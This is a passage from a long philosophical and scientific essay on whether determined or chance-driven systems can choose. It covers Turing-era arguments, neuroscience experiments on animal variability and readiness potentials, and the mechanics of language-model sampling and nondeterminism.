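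The broadcast seems to fit Copeland's reading a little better. Turing called intelligence an emotional concept, but he never said this of free will. He also took seriously the possibility that we have free will but our behaviour gives no sign of it, which makes little sense if having free will is largely a matter of seeming to have it. Copeland treats the sham as Turing's view of the machine, but Turing mentions it only as what would follow from the second way out. Proudfoot can also point to Turing's remark that a surprising machine would have "originated something". She takes Lovelace and Jefferson to have been discussing free will under other names. That is plausible for Jefferson, who used the words "free will", but Lovelace may just have meant that the engine would have no new ideas.

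### Testing Proudfoot's formula

The formula matters whether or not it was Turing's, because it would explain how a wholly determined system can have free will. In Proudfoot's first version, it comes to this:

> Something has free will exactly when it seems free to ordinary observers under ordinary circumstances, where "ordinary" means ordinary in the real world.

In her 2020 article she narrows the condition to computers and makes it only sufficient. A computer has free will *if*, in the actual world, it appears to have it to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience. An educator may be highly competent but must not know in detail how the machine works.

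That last requirement prevents a machine from losing its free will merely because someone learns how it works. Suppose a teacher becomes convinced that her machine makes its own decisions, then reads its design documents and sees only a mechanism. The machine has not changed, and under the formula it keeps its free will, because she is no longer a normal subject once she has read the documents. Similarly, a tomato stays red when someone looks at it under a green lamp.

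But reading the documents ought to make the teacher better at judging the machine, unlike a green lamp, which makes people worse at judging colours. Learning about optics doesn't make a tomato look grey, yet the formula for free will has to exclude the people who know most about the machine. Proudfoot could answer that their knowledge distracts them, as a surgeon may find it hard to see a patient as a person while operating. That may be true of some engineers, but the formula excludes all of them, including any who understand the machine completely and still think it chooses.

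The Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited in 1770, raises a harder problem for Proudfoot's formula. It impressed audiences for decades, but a human player was hiding in the cabinet. In a modern version, a teacher could train a machine for a year while a hidden operator controlled all its replies by radio. The machine would appear to the teacher to be the origin of what it does, so by the formula it would have free will, but the operator would be making the choices. Proudfoot restricts the formula to the actual world to exclude machines that nobody could build, but this one would be easy to build. She could say that a hidden operator makes the conditions abnormal. But the conditions are abnormal because the behaviour comes from somewhere other than the machine, and that is a fact about the machine, not about how anyone responds to it.

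The first version of the formula also wrongly excludes some people who can choose. The patients who imagined playing tennis on request appeared at the bedside to be choosing nothing, and only a scanner showed otherwise. The 2020 version avoids this problem by giving only a sufficient condition, but it therefore cannot show that anything lacks free will, including the toy car.

### Predicting one's own decisions

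Turing's π machine is unpredictable only to people who do not know its rule. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, argues that some unpredictability remains even when the rules are known. He considers "deciders", computer programs that answer yes or no to numbered questions within a time limit. Failing to answer in time counts as no. Using a proof technique adapted from Turing's work in the 1930s, Lloyd argues that no general method can predict every decider's answer to every question and always finish within the same limit.

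Suppose there is. The table shows what it predicts for the first three deciders.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | **No** |

We can use the method to build a contrary program. Given question 1, it predicts decider 1's answer and outputs the opposite. Given question 2, it does the same with decider 2, and so on. In the table it answers no, no and yes, the reverse of the entries in bold. If the method always finishes within the limit, so does the contrary program, which is therefore one of the deciders, say number 500. Given question 500, it must output the opposite of decider 500's answer. But it is decider 500, so it would have to answer both yes and no. So no such method exists, and any general way of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves.

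If the deciders have no time limit, the result is stronger, because no method can always predict what a decider will answer or whether it will ever answer. Lloyd applies both results to a decider that can simulate other deciders, including itself. It cannot answer every question about its own future decisions, and simulating itself to predict a decision takes longer than making the decision. He thinks we feel free because we do not know what we will decide until we have thought it through, which would be true even if everything about us were determined.

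Lloyd turns this into a test with four questions that a system puts to itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system passes, as long as it can get more memory when needed. The system divides memory and processing time among the apps and itself, and it has to run its algorithms to find out what the division will be. He adds that it need not be conscious. But a system can fail to predict its decisions without believing that it is free, and the proof doesn't show that an operating system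 has beliefs. At most, the test identifies systems that would have some grounds for believing they are free if they could have beliefs.

The proof also shows less than Lloyd sometimes suggests. He says that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must on average do at least as much computation as we do, but he proves only that no *general* method is always faster. Many decisions can still be easy to predict. His own example is lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife knew all along what he would have, without simulating his brain, because she had seen him order before.

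It is hard to see why his lunch would be any less a choice because she could foresee it. On List's account, Luther had a choice too, although anyone who knew his convictions could have predicted his refusal. Choosing does not require being unpredictable to others, and the toy car shows that such unpredictability is not sufficient for choice.

### Predictions that the chooser sees

Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, argued that a choice could be open in one sense even if others could predict it perfectly. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), he assumed that any change in what people believe involves a change in their brains. Suppose Ruth is deciding between tea and coffee, and a scientist calculates from the state of her brain that she will have tea. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state from which he calculated. He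 could look instead for a prediction that will be correct if she believes it, but it may be incorrect if she doesn't, so she would not be wrong to doubt it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction Ruth would be right to accept and wrong to reject, even if a scientist who kept his predictions from her would be right every time.

MacKay's argument does not seem to cover some predictions. If Lloyd's wife had announced his order in advance, he would probably have laughed and ordered it anyway. If he would have had the chile rellenos whether or not he believed her, he would have been wrong to reject her prediction. The argument works for a complete description of the brain, because that description has to include the belief itself, but it does not always work for a prediction of the choice.

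MacKay's argument also applies to very simple devices. A lamp with a card reader could be wired to stay off if the card says "on" and to light up if it says "off". No prediction fed into the lamp will come true, though anyone who knows the wiring can predict the lamp perfectly if they don't feed it their prediction. Nobody thinks the lamp is free. MacKay might answer that the lamp cannot accept or reject a prediction because it has no beliefs. That seems right, but then Ruth differs from the lamp because she has beliefs and reasons, and the unpredictability adds little.

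Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, also conclude that the difficulty of predicting a choice is irrelevant to whether it is free. They discuss Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that our will seems free because there is no shortcut to working out what a brain will do. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had objected that a will can seem free without being free. Krumm and Müller imagine a cook, John, who makes a Canadian omelette one morning because he remembers his late wife. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and locked the data in a safe with a computer that simulates everything in the flat. The computer might finish before breakfast or long afterwards. A successful simulation must have the same implications for John's freedom in either case, so its speed doesn't matter.

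They think we should ask instead whether the computer had to reproduce John's memories and feelings to get the right answer. If it found the answer in some unrelated way, John has reason to worry that his thoughts did not produce his choice of breakfast. If every successful simulation must contain a counterpart of those thoughts, then in a sense John himself produces the decision each time, in the kitchen and again in the safe. They call this property *computational sourcehood*. They conjecture that most computations have it but have not been able to prove this.

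This is closer to what matters in choice, because it concerns where a decision comes from rather than who can foresee it. But if most computations have the property, so do many programs that choose nothing. John's case looks like choosing because the computer would have to reproduce thoughts about what to cook and why.

### What people say about determined agents

Surveys can test whether people ordinarily treat unpredictability as part of choice, and if free will depended on how normal observers respond, they could also help to show who has it. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner asked American undergraduates to imagine a supercomputer that deduces everything that will happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Years before a man called Jeremy is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. 76% of the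 students said that he robbed the bank of his own free will, and 67% said that he could have chosen not to. When Jeremy saved a child instead, 68% said that he acted of his own free will, but only 38% said that he could have chosen not to. So most of these students did not think that perfect prediction rules out free will, although they were less consistent about whether Jeremy could have acted otherwise.

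Lloyd cites two surveys to show that most people believe the world is mechanistic, or even deterministic, and still regard themselves as free. One of the two suggests otherwise. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described one universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including human decisions, and another in which they cause everything except human decisions. More than 90% of participants thought the second was more like ours. When asked in general terms, 86% said nobody in the first universe could be fully morally responsible. But when others read about a particular man in that universe who murdered his wife and children, 72% said he was fully responsible. Either the horror of the story distorted their judgement, or the abstract question did not make people think of an actual person.

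Whether people call a determined agent free also depends on how the causes of its decisions are described. In the other survey that Lloyd cites, Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) described some determined agents' decisions as the result of chemical reactions in their brains, and others' as the result of their thoughts, desires and plans. People were considerably more willing to call the second group free. Their reaction resembles that of the second man in Turing's 1948 report, who stops seeing intelligence once he knows the rules, except that here people react to the *kind* of rule. Nahmias and Dylan Murray later found that many people who deny free will in such stories have misread them, taking determinism to mean that an agent's beliefs and wishes have no effect on what the agent does. Determinism does not imply this.

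Consciousness seems to strongly affect whether people attribute free will to an agent. In a 2015 study, Joshua Shepherd described agents that behaved identically, only some of which were conscious. Most participants attributed free will only to the conscious agents. The conscious agents could not have been more surprising than the others, since both kinds behaved the same way.

These studies are good evidence about how people, mainly Americans, use the words "free will" when they read short stories. They cannot show whether a determined agent chooses, just as a survey about whether whales are fish could not settle what whales are. Proudfoot's formula would make an agent's free will depend on people's responses, but it requires responses from teachers who have worked with a machine without knowing how it works. The participants in these studies never met the agents, and they read about what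 caused the agents' decisions before they answered.

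## Determined and chance processes in animals and brains

Animals and people behave variably even when their surroundings stay the same. Biologists have traced some of this variation to its sources and, in a few cases, have found the circuits that increase or decrease it.

### Where the variability comes from

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it can release a chemical transmitter that makes the second neuron more or less likely to spike. Both spiking and transmission across the synapse are noisy, so the same input does not always produce the same response.

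Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that open and close to control the flow of charged atoms. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, jostling molecules make a channel switch shape in less than a millionth of a second. The voltage across the membrane changes only the probability of switching. Transmitter release is also unreliable. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the probability that a spike releases any transmitter between 0.2 and 0.8 at synapses in the brain and spinal cord.

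Other variability only looks like chance. A network of perfectly regular neurons can be chaotic, like the billiard table with an obstacle. Neurons also respond to things the experimenter has not measured, such as signals from elsewhere in the brain or changes in alertness.

Channels and synapses are therefore the best candidates for truly undetermined events. *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* argues that the opening of a channel is itself random, rather than a regular process with some randomness added. It is random in the sense that neuroscientists can't predict it from anything they can measure. But the jostling of molecules behind it could in principle follow deterministic laws, as it does in classical physics. Whether the jostling is undetermined depends on quantum mechanics, which is itself deterministic in the Bohmian interpretation. So nobody knows whether any of the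 variability in a brain is undetermined.

Small events in a brain can have large effects whether or not those events are determined. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, ran simulations of a piece of cortex from identical starting states and switched off different sources of noise. Any remaining noise, or a nudge too small to cause a spike, made the runs diverge, eventually by about the same amount. Synaptic noise had the most influence on how quickly they diverged. Strong signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information, could still make neurons fire at reliable times, with some variation. Computer simulations normally get their noise from pseudo-random generators, which are deterministic, so the result does not require anything undetermined.

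### Flies with nothing to respond to

If an animal's behaviour varies because its surroundings do, holding the surroundings constant should make the behaviour constant too. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tested this with fruit flies in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*. They glued each fly to a small copper hook in the middle of a white, evenly lit cylinder. The fly could beat its wings and try to turn, but it stayed in place and its view never changed. An instrument measured its turning force for 30 minutes. This group had 13 flies, as did each of two comparison groups, in which a fly's attempts to turn rotated a cylinder marked with either a single stripe or a uniform pattern of dashes.

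The flies in the blank cylinder kept making sudden turns. Long gaps between turns were too common for simple noise, which would have spaced the turns like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. A random process whose rate also varied at random could produce gaps of the right lengths, but not in the right order. When Maye and colleagues shuffled the order of each fly's gaps, a measure of their structure changed, so the length of a gap depended partly on what had come before.

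Maye and colleagues then used part of each record to forecast the rest. The forecasts improved when the model allowed for nonlinear effects, in which a small cause can have a disproportionately large result. The researchers concluded that a mechanism in the fly's brain starts turns by itself, and that this mechanism is largely deterministic but unstable, with some noise added.

They call the resulting behaviour "fundamentally indeterministic", but they also say that the processes behind it may well be deterministic, so their meaning is closer to "unpredictable". Their experiment is good evidence that the turns originate in the fly, which partly meets the requirement that a chooser make its selection *itself*. But a thunderstorm also generates its own unpredictable behaviour, and the experiment does not show that the fly compared turning left with turning right.

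Unpredictable turns are probably useful to flies. A male house fly can follow a female's manoeuvres with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds, and if he could predict her turns, he could cut her off. Björn Brembs argues in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* that brains constantly balance the need to vary their behaviour against the need to be efficient. He considers free will a biological trait that even invertebrates have to some degree.

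### Identical fish that behave differently

Individual animals also differ from one another in lasting ways. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose daughters are clones. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, separated 31 of these fish at birth and raised each alone under nearly identical conditions. At seven weeks, they tested each fish four times in an open tank, measuring how far it swam in five minutes. Consistent differences between fish made up about 30% of the variation in activity, though there should have been none if only genes and upbringing made animals different. Fish that had first spent 7 or 28 days in groups differed from one another by about as much.

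In May 2026 the same researchers reported in an *Author Correction* that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. When they repeated the analysis with the right sizes, they found that smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results held.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, investigated when the differences begin. They photographed 26 clones every three seconds during the day for the first 70 days of their lives. The fish already differed consistently on the first day, and the differences grew. The causes therefore probably acted before birth and might include the mother's hormones, chemical marks on the DNA or accidents of development. The fish may also have had slightly different experiences in the hours before the researchers moved them to separate tanks.

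List doubts that psychology is deterministic because genes, upbringing and similar factors explain only part of how people behave. The fish also vary a good deal even when those factors are held nearly constant, but much of that variation seems to come from events that ended before the animal did anything. Unexplained variation is therefore weak evidence that an animal has several courses open to it when it acts.

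### Rats that become random when it pays

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats play a guessing game against a computer. In each round, a rat put its nose into a left or right port. The computer predicted the rat's choice from its earlier choices and rewards, and the rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong. A rat that chose at random would win half the time, whatever prediction method the computer used.

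The rats played against three computer opponents. The weakest exploited a rat's habits only once they became strong enough. Rats won about 42% of their first rounds against it, and some later reached 60%, which means they had learned to predict their opponent. The second exploited even weak habits. The third used machine learning to combine many faint patterns into one strong prediction, and the rats eventually won about 48% of the time against it.

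To find out whether these rats were still learning from their rewards, the experimenters changed the game without any signal so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. A rat that repeated it perfectly would win a third of the rounds, and a rat that chose at random would win about 16%. By the third session, rats that had faced the second opponent were winning about 24%. Rats that had faced the third opponent were winning only 14.5%, even though they had produced the rewarded sequence about as often as the others in the first session. They seemed to have stopped paying attention to which choices were rewarded.

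Tervo and colleagues traced the change to the anterior cingulate cortex, where damage can leave people awake but hardly acting. When they silenced this region with a drug, rats that had mastered left-left-right could no longer produce it reliably. But rats playing the third opponent did just as well as before, so they were apparently not using the region at all.

The signal that disengages it seems to come from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline. When Tervo and colleagues used genetically engineered receptors to strengthen this supply in rats that had faced the second opponent, the rats failed to learn the hidden sequence. Weakening it in rats that had faced the third opponent had the reverse effect, and these rats were winning about 22% of rounds by the third session.

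Animals can also learn to vary their behavior for a reward. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer gave pigeons food for a sequence of eight pecks on two keys only if it differed from their recent sequences. In one condition, it had to differ from the last 50. The pigeons varied their sequences much more than when they got food equally often regardless of what they pecked. Page and Neuringer concluded that reward can strengthen variability itself, as it can strengthen pecking a particular key. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept that animals vary more when rewards depend on it but question this explanation. An animal tends to try other things when a familiar response stops earning a reward. The rule withholds food for any sequence the pigeon has just used, so it might produce variety without the pigeon learning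 to be variable as such.

### Whether regulating randomness is control

When rats faced the third opponent, their brains regulated how far past experience influenced the next move. But once the rats had switched to random play, nothing about their goals favoured left over right in a particular round. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to decide where to eat controls whether to toss it but not how it lands.

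The rats' ability to turn on randomness when it helps is a kind of control, and it counts against Hobart's view that every undetermined swerve is a loss of freedom. If the rats' moves were truly undetermined, each rat had less control over any single move but more over whether it got a reward, because its opponent no longer had a pattern to exploit. This is very different from Hobart's example of legs that carry someone off against his will.

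But the rats regulated their randomness rather badly. They stayed random after the game had changed and a simple pattern would have won more. Against the second opponent, they did not become random enough. When the experimenters strengthened the noradrenaline supply there, the rats' winnings rose from about 41% to 48%. People make a similar mistake. According to *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, players in a competitive game choose more randomly after a loss, and those who do this most tend to perform worse.

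Controlling variability does not require real chance, either. A game program could look for patterns in its opponent's play and switch to a pseudo-random generator when it finds none it can use. It would be fully deterministic and still regulate its variability as the rats did, perhaps better. Tervo and colleagues say that no experiment can prove that the rats' moves were truly random. They suggest that the rats may have won slightly less than half the time because of a small bias, or because the brain contains an imperfect pseudo-random generator.

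### Libet's experiment

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked whether people become aware of a decision before or after the brain begins to carry it out. They used the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that researchers can record from the scalp before a voluntary movement. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe the procedure, which went roughly like this:

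1. A participant watched a dot travelling round a clock face.
2. Whenever the participant felt like it, he or she made a quick movement of the hand.
3. The participant then reported where the dot had been on first becoming aware of wanting to move.
4. The researchers lined up the recordings from many movements at the moment the muscles became active, and averaged them.

Libet tested six people. His main result, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, was that the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported awareness. Many people concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the feeling of deciding comes too late to matter. But Libet thought that people could still consciously veto the movement, and *Free will beyond confusion* points out that later research confirmed that the process he measured need not end in an action.

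Even the strong conclusion would be compatible with choice if the chooser is the whole person, as Huxley thought, and not just the conscious part. That conclusion also depends on the readiness potential being a decision already made.

### Noise that looks like a decision

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that the buildup of brain activity before a voluntary movement could arise without any early decision. Suppose the level of activity starts at 0, goes up or down by 1 with equal chance at each step, and triggers a movement when it first reaches 3. One step before the movement, the level must have been 2. Two steps before, it must have been 1, because if it had been 3 the person would already have moved. Recordings lined up at the moment of movement will therefore show activity climbing from 1 to 2 to 3, although it was never more likely to go up than down.

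Schurger's model is a *leaky stochastic accumulator*. Brain activity tends to sink back, a weak, steady input keeps it near a threshold, and noise finally pushes it across. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) extended the model to noise in which each moment resembles the one before, as in real brain activity. On this account, the decision happens when the activity crosses the threshold, just before the movement, and the early part of the readiness potential's rise mostly results from how researchers select and average their recordings.

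Recent work mostly supports the claim that the early signal is not a finished decision. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people before they moved and asked whether they were preparing to move. Their answers were not related to a build-up of the readiness potential before the interruption. In *From intention to action*, Jeay-Bizot (2026) trained computer programs to distinguish brain activity before a voluntary movement from matched activity with no movement after it. The programs did this well only very close to the movement. Earlier studies seemed to predict movements much sooner, but they compared the activity with an earlier baseline, which can make movements falsely appear predictable early on. Jeay-Bizot concludes that neuroscience has not yet shown that decisions are present in the brain before people are aware of them.

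If the accumulator model is right, noise settled exactly when Libet's participants moved, and they did not learn of their decisions late. They had agreed to move at some point and it did not matter when, so something had to break the tie. Letting noise break it is no worse for free will than tossing a coin to choose between two equally good restaurants.

### Decisions that matter

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas people have reasons for most decisions they care about. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of decision. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which charity might receive $1,000. In others, each charity might receive $500 whichever key they pressed. If noise produces the readiness potential,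 the potential should appear when the choice makes no difference and largely disappear when people decide based on their preferences.

In the experiment by Maoz and colleagues, people took about 2.3 seconds over real choices between charities, and 91% of these choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities. They took about 1 second over pointless choices, which matched the ratings about half the time. A clear readiness potential came before the pointless key presses, but no significant one came before the real choices. The evidence that it was absent before the real choices was inconclusive in the main analysis and moderate when Maoz and colleagues measured from a later baseline.

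Later results do not agree. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), Pech, Caspar, Maoz and colleagues had 50 people choose between options that could earn them money or between options that earned nothing. The readiness potential was somewhat stronger before the choices that could earn money, though some of the comparisons were inconclusive. Participants had to wait a second before responding by squeezing a handgrip, which may explain part of the difference from earlier results. The paper also lists three earlier studies that found no difference in the readiness potential between meaningful and arbitrary actions, including one that compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump.

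Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, found that free choices may form in much the same way as judgements about what we see. They asked 49 adults either to pick one of two colours on a balloon or to accept the only colour shown. In both cases brain signals climbed towards a fixed level before the response, and climbed faster when people responded faster. The signals did not differ reliably between free and forced decisions.

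So the readiness potential does not cleanly separate important decisions from trivial ones. The accumulator model can allow for this, because the accumulating signal may be mostly noise in trivial decisions and mostly the person's preferences and goals in important ones. If preferences can push the signal to the threshold, an early signal may be the person's own weighing of the options, and finding it would not show that the person didn't make the decision.

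### Mitchell and Sapolsky

Two scientists published books in 2023 that draw opposite conclusions from this kind of biology. In *Free Agents*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that the physical details of a brain at one moment do not fix what it will do next, and that this leaves room for the organism as a whole to decide what to do. Evolution and experience have organised its brain so that patterns of activity mean something to it, such as food or danger, and it acts because of what they mean. It can also use noise to generate new options, as in two-stage models.

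The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* that there is no such room. BBC Science Focus' *Here's why you don’t have free will, according to a top neuroscientist* covers his denial of free will. He says that a person acts because neurons fired, and that they fired because of what happened a moment before, the hormones in the blood that morning, and the person's childhood, genes and culture. He challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity is not influenced by any of these. He doubts that quantum events have much effect on behaviour, and says that if they did, they would make it random, not free. His position amounts to the second and third of the four claims, that human behaviour is wholly the product of prior causes and chance, and that nothing whose behaviour is produced this way can choose.

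Part of this dispute is empirical. Experiments and simulations can test whether microscopic noise affects what an animal does or averages out first. Nolte and colleagues' results suggest that noise spreads quickly through a network but that strong input can restrain it, which partly supports both sides. Experiments can also test whether animals regulate their variability to suit their goals, and results from rats support Mitchell on this point. Sapolsky can accept the finding, because the opponent's strength caused the change in the rats' behaviour. The disagreement over the readiness potential affects his argument less than one might expect, because he asks where people's intentions come from, not when people notice them.

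**No behavioural experiment has yet distinguished true indeterminism from hidden causes.** A direct test would have to put an animal in exactly the same state twice, down to its molecules, and see whether it did something different. Nobody can do this, even with clones. Statistical tests can't settle the question either, because a deterministic rule can produce data that look random, as Turing's program at Manchester did. Physicists have used experiments on entangled particles to rule out hidden causes that act only locally, but the results are consistent with Bohmian mechanics, whose hidden causes act nonlocally, and they do little to explain why a rat went left.

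Even if a test could show whether behaviour is determined, the rest of the dispute would remain. Sapolsky would still say that chance is not freedom if behaviour turned out to be undetermined. If everything turned out to be determined, there would be none of the indeterminacy that Mitchell thinks reasons need to affect behaviour, but it is unclear that they need it. Noradrenaline would change a rat's strategy in the same way if every molecule followed deterministic laws, and on List's account of causes as difference-makers, an intention can explain an action in a deterministic world.

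Sapolsky's challenge to find a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on the past has a similar weakness. Such a neuron would also be unaffected by what the animal had learned or wanted, so finding one would not help anyone who thinks that choosing means acting for one's own reasons. The rats that learned the left-left-right sequence chose it because of their history with the two ports, and a rat without that history would have had no reason to prefer it.

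## Whether a language model chooses when it samples an output

Engineers can put a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in nearly the same state twice, which nobody can do with a rat's brain. They can run it on the same text thousands of times, trace any variation to its source and remove it. They can also change one pattern of activity inside the model and see how the output changes. This lets them study the chance in the model's behaviour separately from whatever weighs one option against another, which is hard to do in an animal.

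### From scores to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. A much simpler piece of code then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

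Suppose the text so far is "For lunch I'll have" and only three tokens are possible: "soup" with a score of 2, "salad" with 1 and "pie" with 0. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. Whoever runs the model can set a *temperature*, which divides the scores before this calculation. At a temperature of 0.5 the scores become 4, 2 and 0, so "soup" gets an even larger share.

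| Token | Probability at temperature 1 | Range of draws | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Range of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.67 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.87 | 0 to 0.87 |
| salad | 0.24 | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| pie | 0.09 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 to 1 |

To draw a token, the program takes a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. A draw of 0.70 gives "salad" at temperature 1 but "soup" at temperature 0.5. The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, so restarting the generator with the same seed produces 0.70 again and, if the scores are the same, the same word. At temperature 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score, without a draw.

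### Different answers at temperature 0

A language model often produces different texts from the same prompt even at temperature 0, when it takes the most likely token at each step instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 1,000 runs of a large Qwen3 model at this setting with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

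The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up its sums. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the texts may differ from then on.

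Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, and all 1,000 runs then gave the same text. In a test with a smaller model, the fastest deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built on this work in its own software for running models.

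Even before the fix, the server would have given the same outputs if it had received exactly the same requests from everybody. The variation seemed random to each user because they couldn't see the other users' requests.

### What the draw contributes

Neither the random number nor the traffic on the server is related to the merits of soup or salad. If a draw of 0.70 produces "salad" where 0.60 would have produced "soup", nothing the network has computed explains the difference. The luck objection to libertarian theories of free will seems to apply straightforwardly here.

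The network determines how much the random draw of each token matters. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with *entropy*, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote its own replies, the median entropy was 0.02, roughly the entropy when one token has a probability of 0.997 and another has the rest. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74. Some of this gap comes from the chat format, but when five models read replies to the same prompts, each had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's.

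The same study prompted the model to think of a food, a sport or a philosopher and describe it, 50 times each at temperature 1. Its answers covered far fewer topics than those of the *base model*, the version trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. So the draw often has little effect on which topic the model describes. Like the rats that played at random only against a strong opponent, the model varies more in some circumstances than in others, and something other than the draw causes the difference.

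If a language model chooses, it must do so through the network's computation, either at a single step or over many. At temperature 0, nothing else could make the choice.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that nothing in a language model amounts to free will of the kind that responsibility requires. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
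2. Committing oneself requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to attribute one's actions to oneself.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will is, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to attribute actions to themselves, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

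Keshet supports (1) by comparing someone who deliberately deceives a person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment, even if a bad one.

A state has *intrinsic intentionality*, the main term in (2), if it is about something for the being that has the state. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only *derived* intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. A wrong reading makes the thermometer faulty, but not mistaken in the way a person is who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't. Keshet thinks that promising requires the intrinsic kind, since people who promise understand what they have bound themselves to do and can tell whether they have done it.

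Claim (3) does not require indeterminism. Keshet says that free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and that his view is consistent with compatibilism.

Most of the paper defends (4). Keshet argues that training teaches a model statistical patterns in language and not what words mean. Following the philosopher John Searle, Keshet holds that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough to understand them. Models trained only on text also have no contact with what words refer to. Models that process images have some, but Keshet thinks it is limited, because they often rely on the text and neglect the image. Keshet adds that sampling varies the output without making the model its author.

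Keshet is right about sampling, but this part of his argument counts only against the view that the random draw makes a model free. It gives no reason to deny that a model at temperature 0 chooses. His claim that models learn from existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training, is true only of the first stage. In later stages, many models learn from text they have sampled themselves, and the training favours outputs that solve a problem or that people prefer. A model trained this way has learned more than which words usually follow which.

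Keshet also argues that a model's behaviour depends on statistical correlations and therefore not on reasons. This is close to Haldane's mistake about chemistry and logic, because a network that computes probabilities might also respond to reasons, depending on what the computation keeps track of.

Keshet's argument concerns responsibility, which requires more than choice. Steward's cat, for example, settles which way to run without being to blame for anything. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out, despite the paper's title, that a model chooses without being responsible for its choices.

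### Martela's case for functional free will

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He considers agents that combine a language model with a memory, a planning component and a way of acting. Such an agent sets its own goals, breaks them into concrete plans and revises its tactics based on the results. Martela argues that these agents have *functional free will*, which something has if we cannot understand and predict its behavior without assuming that it has free will. He uses List's three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

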